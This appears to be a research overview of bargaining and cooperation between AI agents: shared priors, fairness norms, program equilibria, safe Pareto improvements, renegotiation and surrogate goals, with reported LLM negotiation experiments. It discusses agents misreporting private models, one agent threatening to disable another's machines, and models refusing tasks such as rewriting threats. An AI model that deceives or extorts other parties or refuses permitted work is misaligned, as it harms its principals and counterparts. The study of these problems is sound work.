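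The principals could avoid the problem by building one agent together or by choosing their separate agents together. A commenter pointed out that principals who could coordinate this closely might as well deploy a single agent. Clifton's least demanding suggestion is that the principals agree only on how their agents will choose among equilibria and form a common prior when the stakes are high. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes another approach, which is to change the rules so that everyone does better however the agents would have played.

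### Holding different priors

Clifton illustrates the problem of different priors with a threat. In the cluster example, suppose research says it has set up a program that will disable security's machines unless security accepts Plan A. Accepting gives security −1. Refusing gives it −2 if the program exists and 0 if research is bluffing. If *p* is the probability that security gives to the program's existence, security should give in when

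−2*p* < −1

which means when *p* is above 50%. Assume that research would make the same threat if it were bluffing, so that hearing the threat tells security nothing. Assume also that carrying it out would hurt research too, so research sets up the program only if it expects security to give in. The result then depends on security's probability and on what research thinks that probability is:

| Security's probability | Research's estimate of it | Result |
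|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Research sets up the program and security gives in |
| 40% | 40% | Research does not set up the program |
| 60% | 40% | Research does not set up the program |
| 40% | 60% | Research sets up the program, security refuses, and the program disables the machines |

One mistaken estimate causes the worst result for both agents. If they share a prior and know that they do, the research agent never carries out its threat. But it can still extort the security agent. With a shared prior of 60%, the security agent accepts a plan it would otherwise have vetoed.

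The agents can't get a shared prior by averaging the probabilities they report, because security would gain by understating the probability that the threat is real. Clifton suggests that the principals agree beforehand on a formula for scoring how well a probability fits the data both agents have seen. If a shared log showed that 3 of the last 10 such threats were real, a standard formula would give 30%, and neither agent would have to report anything. But this method ignores evidence that only one agent has, and there may be little shared data about rare and serious threats.

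Clifton defends choosing a prior by agreement, even though an agent's prior is supposed to be what it believes. Clifton argues that many priors may be reasonable, especially if an agent's "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network.

### Different standards of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) studies agents that know each other's payoffs but follow different ideas of fairness. Such disagreements are easy to settle when the game is symmetric. For example, the two companies that prefer different message formats can toss a fair coin, which satisfies any rule that treats them alike.

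In asymmetric games, treating the players alike still excludes some outcomes. Suppose two players can get either (15, 10) or (1, 11). Swapping the players turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), which is worse for both of them than (15, 10), so no impartial rule that respects joint gains would choose it. But several reasonable outcomes can remain. In *Bach or Stravinsky*, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. These illustrative payoffs fit the asymmetric version that Stastny and colleagues describe:

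| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Standard that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | Highest total |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | Highest minimum |
| A fair coin decides for both | 3 | 1.5 | Largest product (Nash's rule) |
| They choose different concerts | 0 | 0 | None |

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a repeated version of this game and on a game where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. In this coin game, the agents can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which produces the highest total reward but benefits one agent more. Each agent can also take certain coins alone, so a pair that values fairness might sometimes let the disadvantaged agent do this. For comparison, the researchers used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, each of which has one obvious way to cooperate.

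The agents were trained with two methods. In one, called LOLA, each agent considers how its behaviour will change what the other learns. In the other, a version of tit for tat, the agents learn a joint plan that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and each learns to punish a partner that departs from it. Some of the tit-for-tat agents maximised total reward, and others used a measure that penalised inequality.

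Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the two comparison games. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same measure of welfare did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different measures did much worse. Any outcome that was best by either measure received full marks, so the drop reflects a real failure to cooperate.

In Bach or Stravinsky, tit-for-tat agents and partners with a different standard of fairness kept choosing different concerts, because the agents could respond only to cheating and didn't treat the disagreement as cheating. In the coin game, the agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

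### Agents that can change their standard

To fix this, Stastny and colleagues designed *norm-adaptive* tit-for-tat agents, each with a set of acceptable standards. An agent starts with one standard from its set. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again at random from the set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits no accepted standard. In Bach or Stravinsky, these agents came close to the Pareto frontier, and coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. Cooperation also improved significantly in the coin game, even when only one agent could adapt.

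But an adaptable agent is easy to exploit. If player 1 accepts either standard and player 2 accepts only equality, they always settle on Stravinsky. The table below uses the payoffs from the concert example and ignores the rounds the agents spend finding a common standard.

| | Player 2 accepts either standard | Player 2 accepts only equality |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts either standard | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
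| Player 1 accepts only the highest total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, now between the principals who choose the agents' standards. With these numbers, a principal does better with a stubborn agent if they think the other principal's agent has less than a one-in-three chance of being stubborn. If both principals think this and choose stubborn agents, the agents never agree. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental, because whatever helps an agent cope with other standards also lets a less flexible partner get its way.

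The experiments used small programs, a short list of standards and fully known payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems would fail. Language models seem to err towards flexibility. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared players in the same bargaining game and found that people made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and programs that maximised their expected gain often refused. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), language models reached agreements easily, but these were seldom both efficient and fair. Claude came close to the Pareto frontier most often, in 21.2% of its results. Only 8.5% of its results were also reasonably balanced, which on the frontier meant that neither side got less than about 28% of the gains.

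A language model may also fail to follow the standard it has been given. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) had models negotiate while instructed to follow particular ethical theories. One agent scored higher on the measure that matched utilitarianism when instructed to give priority to the worst off (5.54) than when instructed to be utilitarian (5.17). A partner trying to infer this agent's standard from its behaviour could easily get it wrong.

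The negotiations did not fully converge on a fair outcome, which the paper attributes to Arrow's impossibility theorem. That theorem limits the rules that can combine individuals' rankings into a group ranking, but it doesn't rule out negotiators settling on one outcome. It also doesn't apply to Nash's rule, which uses the size of each agent's gains as well as their order.

### Building a shared model

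Agents may disagree about much more than one probability or one standard. They may have different lists of possible actions or different estimates of what each outcome is worth. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposed that they first agree on a model of the dispute and then use it to reach a deal:

1. Each agent reports its private model, which it may have distorted.
2. If the reports differ by more than a set amount, the agents refuse to combine them and act on their own models.
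3. Otherwise, they average the reports.
4. They solve the averaged game using a rule they both accept, and each plays its part.

Clifton illustrates this with "noisy Chicken". Two agents play Chicken once, and each sees the payoffs with a random error. Each agent works out which player should give way to produce the highest total payoff, then plays its own part. The errors are independent and equally likely to favour either player, so there are four equally likely cases. The agents agree about who should give way in two of them, both give way in the third, and both insist in the fourth. Agents who act only on their own observations therefore clash a quarter of the time. If they instead average honest reports of what they observed, they both solve the same game and never clash.

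But agent 1 has a reason to overstate how much it would gain by insisting, and agent 2 has a reason to understate that gain. Averaging the reports halves the effect of each lie but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If both lie by the same amount, the lies cancel in the average but push the reports further apart, which makes refusal more likely.

The agents can deter large lies by refusing reports that differ too much, but honest reports also differ by chance. Suppose each agent's error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability of refusal is then:

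| Largest difference the agents accept | Both honest | One exaggerates by σ | One exaggerates by 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 16% | 26% | 76% |
| 4σ | 0.5% | 1.7% | 24% |
| 8σ | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.02% |

A strict limit makes lying risky but also rejects many pairs of honest agents. Checking rejected agents afterwards and readmitting the honest ones wouldn't help, because an agent that could prove its honesty wouldn't need the limit in the first place. Honest agents whose estimates are far apart usually disagree about who should give way, so with a limit of 2σ, more than 40% of refusals between honest agents end in conflict.

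Clifton simulated 1,000 games with a limit of 8σ, chosen by trial and error, and lies of up to σ. If σ is also the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the agents would almost never have refused. The simulation therefore illustrates averaging better than it illustrates how refusal deters lies. Agents that could verify parts of each other's models would depend less on refusal.

The proposal also doesn't remove the need to choose a prior. The best limit depends on how large honest errors usually are and how much agents can gain by lying, and the agents learn both from their training environments. The mix of environments acts as a prior, and developers who use different mixes may produce agents with incompatible limits. The developers also have to agree on how to combine the models and how to solve the combined model, so they face an equilibrium selection problem too. Clifton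 acknowledges both difficulties.

A shared model can also be wrong. In Clifton's example, agents underestimate how often a warning system will falsely report a nuclear launch. They might agree to keep their weapons on a sensitive trigger because their model implies that nobody will ever launch.

### When agents must agree about the facts

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents that start with the same prior and update by Bayes' rule must give an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge (*Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, 2026).

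To prove this, let *M* be everything about the situation that is common knowledge between the two agents. Ann's private information divides *M* into separate cases. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the event is *a*, her probability must be *a* in every case, so the average over all of *M* is also *a*. The same argument gives *b* for Bob. Since they share a prior, both averages are the probability of the same event given *M*, so *a* = *b*.

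Agents can reach this point by repeatedly telling each other their probabilities. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of four servers, and Plan C will start late if the fault is in server 1 or 4. Research can tell only whether the fault is in servers 1 and 2 or in servers 3 and 4. Finance can tell only whether it is in server 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The fault is in server 1.

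Research says there is a 1/2 chance of a delay. Finance has ruled out server 4, so it says 1/3. Research already knew that the fault wasn't in server 4, so it says 1/2 again. If the fault were in server 3, research would have learned from finance's answer that it wasn't in server 4, and would have said 0. Finance can therefore rule out server 3, and it changes its answer to 1/2. The agents now agree, although neither has shown the other its logs.

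Real agents rarely have exact common knowledge, particularly if their messages can get lost. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the theorem to approximate common knowledge and gives a bound on how far apart the agents' probabilities can be. The conversation may also take a long time. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who name the action they expect to be best may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits, even in games that can be solved with little communication.

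Agents can agree about the facts and still have conflicting goals. Research and finance can agree on the chance of a delay and every number in the original table, while research still prefers Plan D and finance prefers Plan C. Agreeing on a probability can even remove a deal, as it would have for the buyer and seller who bet on a machine's output test.

Conflicting goals can also stop agents from agreeing about the facts, because the server conversation works only if both agents report honestly.

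### The cost of agreement in larger groups

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a paper first released in 2025, asks how much *N* agents must communicate to agree about *M* objectives. The agents may start with different priors. They count as agreeing if, with high probability, every two agents' estimates of each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proved that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

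*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Greater precision raises the bound more slowly, since reducing ε from 10% to 1% only doubles it. The bound holds for every communication method, even if the agents are honest and have unlimited computing power.

The bound alone is manageable for a small group of programs. With ten agents, 100 objectives and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, or roughly 8 kilobytes, if the unspecified constant is 1. It becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows with the number of possible situations. For example, 40 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a trillion ways, and needing a separate objective for each combination would make the bound more than a trillion times higher than for a single objective.

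Nayebi also proved a higher bound for a narrower class of methods, in which agents first construct a common prior and no message changes their beliefs too abruptly. Here the number of possible situations, *D*, matters even if there are few objectives:

*M* × *N*² × (*D*ν + log(1/ε))

where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are at the start. Agreement is still possible in principle, and Nayebi gives a procedure that reaches it, but the guaranteed limit on its length grows with the seventh power of the number of agents.

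Nayebi advises seeking agreement on a small set of objectives. Agents with vetoes may need to agree on even less, since they can accept a plan without agreeing on what it is worth to each of them.

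## Commitments and improvements that need no shared forecast

Agents can all accept a deal that one of them later wants to veto. In the cluster example, all three agents would accept the lottery over Plans A and B that Nash's rule picks, but whichever plan is drawn, one of them would rather refuse it. If the agents kept their vetoes after the draw, they would always end up with no deal.

To use the lottery, the teams need a *commitment*, which is a binding restriction on an agent's later choices. It must also be credible, meaning that the others have reason to believe it. Before the draw, the teams could pay the running costs into a joint account and hand the cluster's controls to a scheduling program, so that the loser could not refuse to pay or to give up control.

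Commitments can also help agents that have different forecasts of one another's behavior. Some agreements improve on whatever the agents would otherwise have done, so the agents can accept them without agreeing on what that would have been.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

An unconditional promise is easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one agent promises to cooperate, the other does better by defecting. The first agent would rather promise to cooperate only if the other does, but the other may also be waiting for a promise before it commits.

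Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how software can get around this. Each player submits a program that can read the other's text before choosing a move. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect and leave the switcher worse off than if both had cooperated. The program compares the two texts without having to run or predict the other program, so it avoids the endless loop of agents simulating each other.

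The method extends to any number of players. They all submit the same program, which specifies each player's part in an agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the program has the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can impose on it. Tennenholtz proved that any strategies can form such an equilibrium if they give each player at least that minimum. In the cluster example, the minimum is the no-deal utility of zero, so either Plan C or Plan D could be an equilibrium. Programs that read each other can therefore make a deal binding, but the agents still have to choose which deal. For the lottery over A and B, the programs would also need to share one random draw, because the players in Tennenholtz's proof randomise independently.

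Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If two companies wrote the same program but one added a comment, the texts would differ and both programs would defect. Cooper and colleagues instead study programs that run each other, so programs that act the same are treated the same. To keep the simulation from running forever, a program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. If the probability is 1%, two such programs run each other about 100 layers deep on average. The program in the deepest layer cooperates, and every layer above copies it.

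### What agents do before they bargain

In Tennenholtz's model, players submit their programs at the same time, but real agents may need time to make a commitment and to check someone else's. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, leaving two successors that together demand 120% of the resource and can't back down.

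Each AI could instead promise to drop its demand if it discovers that the two demands conflict. But the other AI could exploit this promise by demanding more, so an AI that expects this may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

In June 2026, DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, set out what agents can do before bargaining begins. In this model, bargaining starts once each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. Until then, an agent has three kinds of action:

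- Commit: it can settle on a program, or only rule some out, for example by promising never to accept less than half. It can also hand its remaining decisions to a successor.
- Control what it learns: it can open or close the channels through which it would find out about the other's commitments.
- Prepare: it can think further, or develop the ability to make more complicated commitments.

An agent might refuse information to protect itself. Suppose Alice wants to commit to a conditional program but can't yet prove that she has. Bob could use the delay to lock in a high demand, which helps him only if she hears about it and gives way. If she visibly stops listening until her own commitment is ready, he has less reason to try. But Bob could also stop listening, and then each might lock in a high demand without seeing the other's.

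DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume that agents play an equilibrium, so they can make incompatible demands even when they know each other's payoffs. It does assume only two agents, with fully credible commitments and no private information. DiGiovanni doubts that imperfect credibility or private information would change which remedies look most promising. But when agents have vetoes, private information deserves more weight than DiGiovanni gives it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every voluntary procedure, so two traders who already know their own values can't avoid its result by committing to clever programs.

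### Improving a game without predicting it

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the rules of an interaction that leaves every agent at least as well off, however they would have played the original. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for principals who send representatives to play for them. The principals jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the principals do.

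Two parties that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as it would have had of winning the war. This avoids the destruction, but the parties have to agree on each side's odds of winning. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a method that doesn't require such agreement.

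Their example is a game of Chicken in which each player dares or swerves. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede voluntarily because swerving is always better for it. The usual remedy for Chicken, tossing a coin to decide who dares, gives each player an average of only 3, whereas a player who expects to dare while the other swerves expects 5.

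The players instead commit to a *token game*. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices together. These words have no effect by themselves, but the players have promised to act on them as follows:

| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
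| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

Every payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, which is higher than before except for the 5 for daring alone, which is unchanged. A player therefore gains by agreeing unless they are certain of getting 5, in which case they lose nothing.

The token game gives the players the same incentives as the original because it only rescales their utilities. In the original game, a player who dares gets 2 more than by swerving if the other player swerves, and 10 less if the other dares. In the token game these differences are 1 and 5, so their ratio is the same. Both games have an equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 1/6, and the average payoff there is 2.67 in the original and 3.83 in the token game.

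Making a crash less harmful without changing the other payoffs could backfire. If each player got −2 when both dared, each would dare with probability 40% in the corresponding equilibrium. The chance of a crash would rise from about 3% to 16%, and the average payoff would fall to 2.2.

The same method works for the cluster when research can refuse Plan C and finance can refuse Plan D. Suppose all three agents commit to replacing each result with a draw:

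| Who refuses | Original result | New result | Research | Finance | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | C or D, by coin toss | A 32.5%, B 67.5% | 2.5 → 2.58 | 4.5 → 6.70 | 3.5 → 3.73 |
| Finance | C | A 28%, B 72% | 2 → 2.08 | 6 → 6.88 | 4 → 4.04 |
| Research | D | A 37%, B 63% | 3 → 3.07 | 3 → 6.52 | 3 → 3.41 |
| Both | No deal | A 8.3%, B 72.9%, otherwise no deal | 0 → 0.10 | 0 → 6.16 | 0 → 4.29 |

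Everyone gains in every row. Research still does better by refusing only if it thinks finance is less than 20% likely to refuse, and finance's threshold is still one in three. Security makes no choice in this game, so the draws only have to raise its payoffs. Research and finance can go on disagreeing about which of them will back down, because the draws are better for both, no matter who is right. But the agents have to be bound by the draws.

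Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players never choose an action if another action is better whatever the other players do, and that players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scaling of each player's utilities. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) relies on similar assumptions to compare games without forecasting how anyone will play them. Real agents may not meet the second assumption. A language model might dare more readily when the worst payoff is −2 than when it is −9, even though the ratios are identical, and the improvement would then no longer be safe.

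### How often such improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, with every payoff drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They checked which kinds of commitment allowed a safe improvement. The last column covers only the games in which both players could gain.

| What the players can commit to | An improvement exists | Both players can gain | Both have the same favourite |
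|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| A token game | 9% | 8% | 61% |
| A token game and destroying some of their own utility | 11% | 8% | 61% |
| A token game and payments to each other | 46% | 13% | 37% |
| Giving representatives different goals | 6% | 6% | 97% |

Payments make the largest difference, but 71% of the improvements they allow can help only one player. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, the best possible improvement raises player 1's crash payoff from −9 to −6 and leaves player 2's at −9. Player 2 loses nothing by agreeing but has no reason to insist on it. Both players can gain in 13% of games, which is probably a better measure of how often two self-interested agents would adopt such an improvement.

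These percentages come from random tables of numbers rather than actual disputes, so they are weak evidence of how often companies' agents could use the method. They are more useful for comparing the kinds of commitment.

Outsiders can make improvements possible in almost any game. In the Chicken game without the option to concede, for example, the payoffs total −18 if both players dare and 6 otherwise. The players can commit to a token game in which they write down their moves and never crash. If both write "dare", they take an outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to whoever holds a certificate, so each still ends up with −9. They sell the certificate beforehand and split the price, which they keep whatever happens. A buyer who thinks each player will dare with probability 1/6 values the certificate at 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67.

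This is insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum and pay out when things go badly. The buyer makes a forecast, so the players don't need one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require that the buyer have no other contact with the players and that the price stay hidden until the game is over, so the sale doesn't affect how they play. The players also need a form of money that everyone values in proportion to its amount.

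### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents with good forecasting methods may still be unsure whether to offer an improvement, because an agent that appears willing to soften a conflict might get a worse deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied when agents that maximise expected utility would choose to offer one.

They give the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get zero. The assistants can read each other's programs, but that doesn't prevent a clash. Each may expect the other to use a program that demands its own favourite slot and gives way only to an opponent that always insists. If so, each expects to do best by always insisting on its own favourite, and the meeting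 doesn't happen.

A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage to whatever strategy the agent was going to use:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the original strategy.
2. If it does, work out what the two original strategies would produce together.
3. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, keep the original result.

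In the example, both assistants could still demand their favourite slots and fall back on the third slot when they clash. Each would then get 1 instead of 0 without weakening its original demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that an agent never expects to lose by adding this fallback stage if it is certain that the others won't treat it worse for doing so.

The agents might still propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable results, which can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient result from the overlap. Each agent can safely accept results that are good for itself and give the other agent no more than the least that agent could get from any efficient result. In the scheduling example, the first assistant accepts anything that gives it at least 1 and the other exactly 1,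 and the second does the reverse, so the sets overlap where both get 1.

The general guarantee is that each agent gets at least its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. Bargaining harder against an agent that uses the fallback brings no extra reward, because the fallback never gives its opponent more than the opponent could have got by conceding completely. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair or on how likely they were to clash.

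How much this guarantee is worth depends on what happens without a deal. In the scheduling example, every efficient outcome beats having no meeting, so the guarantee is valuable. But suppose two agents are dividing money, and a veto by either leaves both with nothing. An agent that concedes everything also gets nothing, so the guarantee gives it no more than its veto already does. The guarantee matters most when a failed negotiation is worse than surrender, as in a destructive war.

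*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's summary of the result, lists its main requirements. The agents must commit independently of each other, it must be common knowledge that their commitments are credible, and no agent may expect the others to bargain harder because it has added the second stage. The agents must also know each other's payoffs, though Macé and colleagues think they could relax this requirement.

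The Center on Long-Term Risk has since acknowledged a flaw in the version with sets. The program offers its fallback even to agents that respond by bargaining harder, so those agents can exploit it. Making the offer conditional on the other agent's behaviour seems to solve the problem, but the Center still has to confirm this formally.

### Surrogate goals

An agent can change which threats others have reason to make, instead of renegotiating after a clash. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.

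Bob could give his agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from things he values. For example, the agent might care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses, she loses no more than she would have with the advertisement threat, and Bob loses nothing.

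In the cluster example, this could limit the damage when research threatens to disable security's machines and wrongly expects security to give in. With a suitable surrogate goal, security's agent would respond to research's threat to waste some of research's own computing time as it would to a threat against security's machines. If research made the same mistake, it would lose that computing time, but security's machines would survive.

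If Alice's two threats cost her the same and work equally well, she has no reason to prefer the one that can't hurt Bob. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making that threat slightly more attractive to her. For example, Bob's agent could be as likely to give in when she threatens to burn $95 as when she threatens to spend $100 on advertisements. The agent would then give in very slightly more often for a given cost to Alice, but she would have a reason to choose the harmless threat.

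In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which they believe is the first experimental work on this idea. They tested whether language models would react to threats of burning money as they normally react to ordinary threats. GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat that cost the threatener the same, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas.

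They compared four methods:

- Prompting: they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: they trained the model further so that it gave its usual response to an ordinary threat when it faced the matching surrogate threat.
- Three steps: one prompt asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, a second rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one, and a third asked for a response. The third prompt didn't mention surrogate goals.
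- Three steps with a model that they had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning reproduced the models' usual responses most closely. The three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a fire approaching a house with cash inside. A model with a surrogate goal should act in these scenarios as it did before. The three-step method changed the models' probability of acting to save the money by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% if the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10% if it didn't. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard ability tests, largely because the model more often refused to answer. The other methods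 had little or no effect on the scores.

The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the paper appeared, and the fine-tuning dated from April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better, but the three-step method should keep its advantage because it separates the final decision from any mention of a surrogate goal.

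The researchers had to adjust the prompts to get behaviour worth copying. In early tests, some models almost never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The experiment also had no live threatener, so it tested whether a model can respond to both threats alike, but not whether another agent would believe this and switch to the harmless threat.

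### Checking what an agent has committed to

All of these methods depend on credible commitments, but language models are hard to inspect. Even someone with a complete copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't tell from them how it will respond to an unusual offer. Comparing program texts works for short programs or exact copies of one model, but agents from different companies will rarely be either.

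Agents can avoid some of this difficulty by making promises that others can check afterwards, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) propose in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. In a token game, everybody sees the tokens and can tell whether each player kept its promise, without inspecting how it chose its token. The check comes too late to stop a player from breaking its promise, so the players also need a penalty. After a draw that picks Plan A, security gains 1 by backing out, so the risk of losing a deposit worth more than 1 to it would be enough to deter it.

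Developers could also keep the commitment outside the model. DiGiovanni mentions software that separates an agent's initial demands from the rules for renegotiating them. A short program that everyone can read could collect each language model's demand and take control of the resources if the demands clash. The other agents would then need to trust this program rather than the models.

Verifying what an agent would have done in different circumstances is harder. An agent might worry that its counterpart raised its demand because it knew a fallback was available, and the readable program wouldn't show this. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the renegotiation result depends on agents being able to check such things precisely. The Center wants to find out whether surrogate goals would be easier to verify, since a counterpart might only have to confirm that the agent's goal had changed.

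### Disagreeing about which improvement to adopt

Two agents can both want an improvement and still disagree about which one. In the earlier war example, one side might accept only a lottery that matched its chances of winning, while the other insisted on equal odds. The random games suggest a trade-off between how often both players can gain and how often they agree on the best improvement. Token games with payments offered improvements for both players more often than any other method, but the players usually preferred different ones. When the principals changed their representatives' goals instead, improvements were rarer, but the players nearly always preferred the same one.

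Choosing between improvements can also require a forecast. In the cluster example, a new set of draws could give research 0.40 instead of 0.10 if both agents refuse, but only 3.01 instead of 3.07 if research alone refuses. Research would prefer the new set if it expected finance to refuse, and the earlier set if it expected finance to give way. Either set is better for research than the original game whatever it expects, so the forecast affects only how much research gains.

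The agents could treat this as a separate bargaining problem, with the original game as the no-deal outcome, and apply Nash's rule or another that they accept. If they still can't agree, they play the original game and may end up with nothing. Renegotiation with sets can guarantee each agent its minimum without requiring both to name the same improvement, but only if the flaw in the program is repaired.

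### Whether cheaper conflict makes agents more aggressive

People with good insurance sometimes take more risks, and agents that expect conflict to do less harm might likewise make higher demands. A token game preserves the incentives of the game it replaces, but an agent might still adopt a tougher strategy earlier because it expects a token game later.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could reassure the other side. One is *participation independence*, which means that an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme, so the counterpart doesn't face a higher demand for joining. Renegotiation programs meet this condition when agents choose them independently, because the programs keep the agents' original demands and change only what happens after those demands clash.

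*Foreknowledge independence* is stricter, because the agent must also make the same demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the counterpart would not join. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone because it expects most counterparts to have a fallback, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that this one had none. The agent meets the first condition but violates foreknowledge independence. If the counterpart stays out of the scheme, the extra 10 percentage points make a real conflict more likely.

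The Center hasn't settled whether agents need the stricter condition. If they do, the order of a developer's decisions matters. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about the harmless threats, so it has a reason not to provoke them when it sets its demands. A developer that sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal later knows that the threats will target something it doesn't value. It could then build an agent that bargains too hard against anyone who ignores the surrogate goal and threatens the developer's real interests.

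## What language-model agents do when they negotiate

If the finance agent knew exactly what each plan was worth to the research agent, it could tell when the research agent was bluffing. It could also work out the worst deal the research agent would accept, and hold out for that deal. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten recent language models use such information. In the main tests, copies of one model played every role, and each copy had instructions to get as much as it could for itself.

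### Finding a trade and capturing its gains

In one game, two agents own different amounts of two goods and exchange up to eight messages about a swap. Either can refuse to trade, and then both keep what they have. Each agent can see what the other owns. The researchers varied what it knew about the other's preferences:

- Least information: only what the other agent chooses to reveal.
- Coarse information: which good the other agent values more.
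- Full information: exactly how much each good is worth to the other agent.

The rules for building markets produce cases like this one. Ann has three units of X and one of Y, and Bob has one of X and three of Y. Each unit of X is worth 45 to Ann and 95 to Bob, and each unit of Y is worth 55 to Ann and 5 to Bob.

| Swap | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
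| Ann gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If Ann knows only that Bob prefers X, she can be sure that an equal swap helps them both. If she knows his exact values, she can be sure that he would still gain by giving three Y for one X. That swap quadruples her gain but cuts the total by a third. Erdogan and colleagues call finding a beneficial trade *value discovery* and getting a larger share of the gains *value capture*. To tell the two apart, they scored both the final outcome and the best acceptable proposal that either agent made, because agents that propose a good trade and then settle for a worse one haven't failed at discovery.

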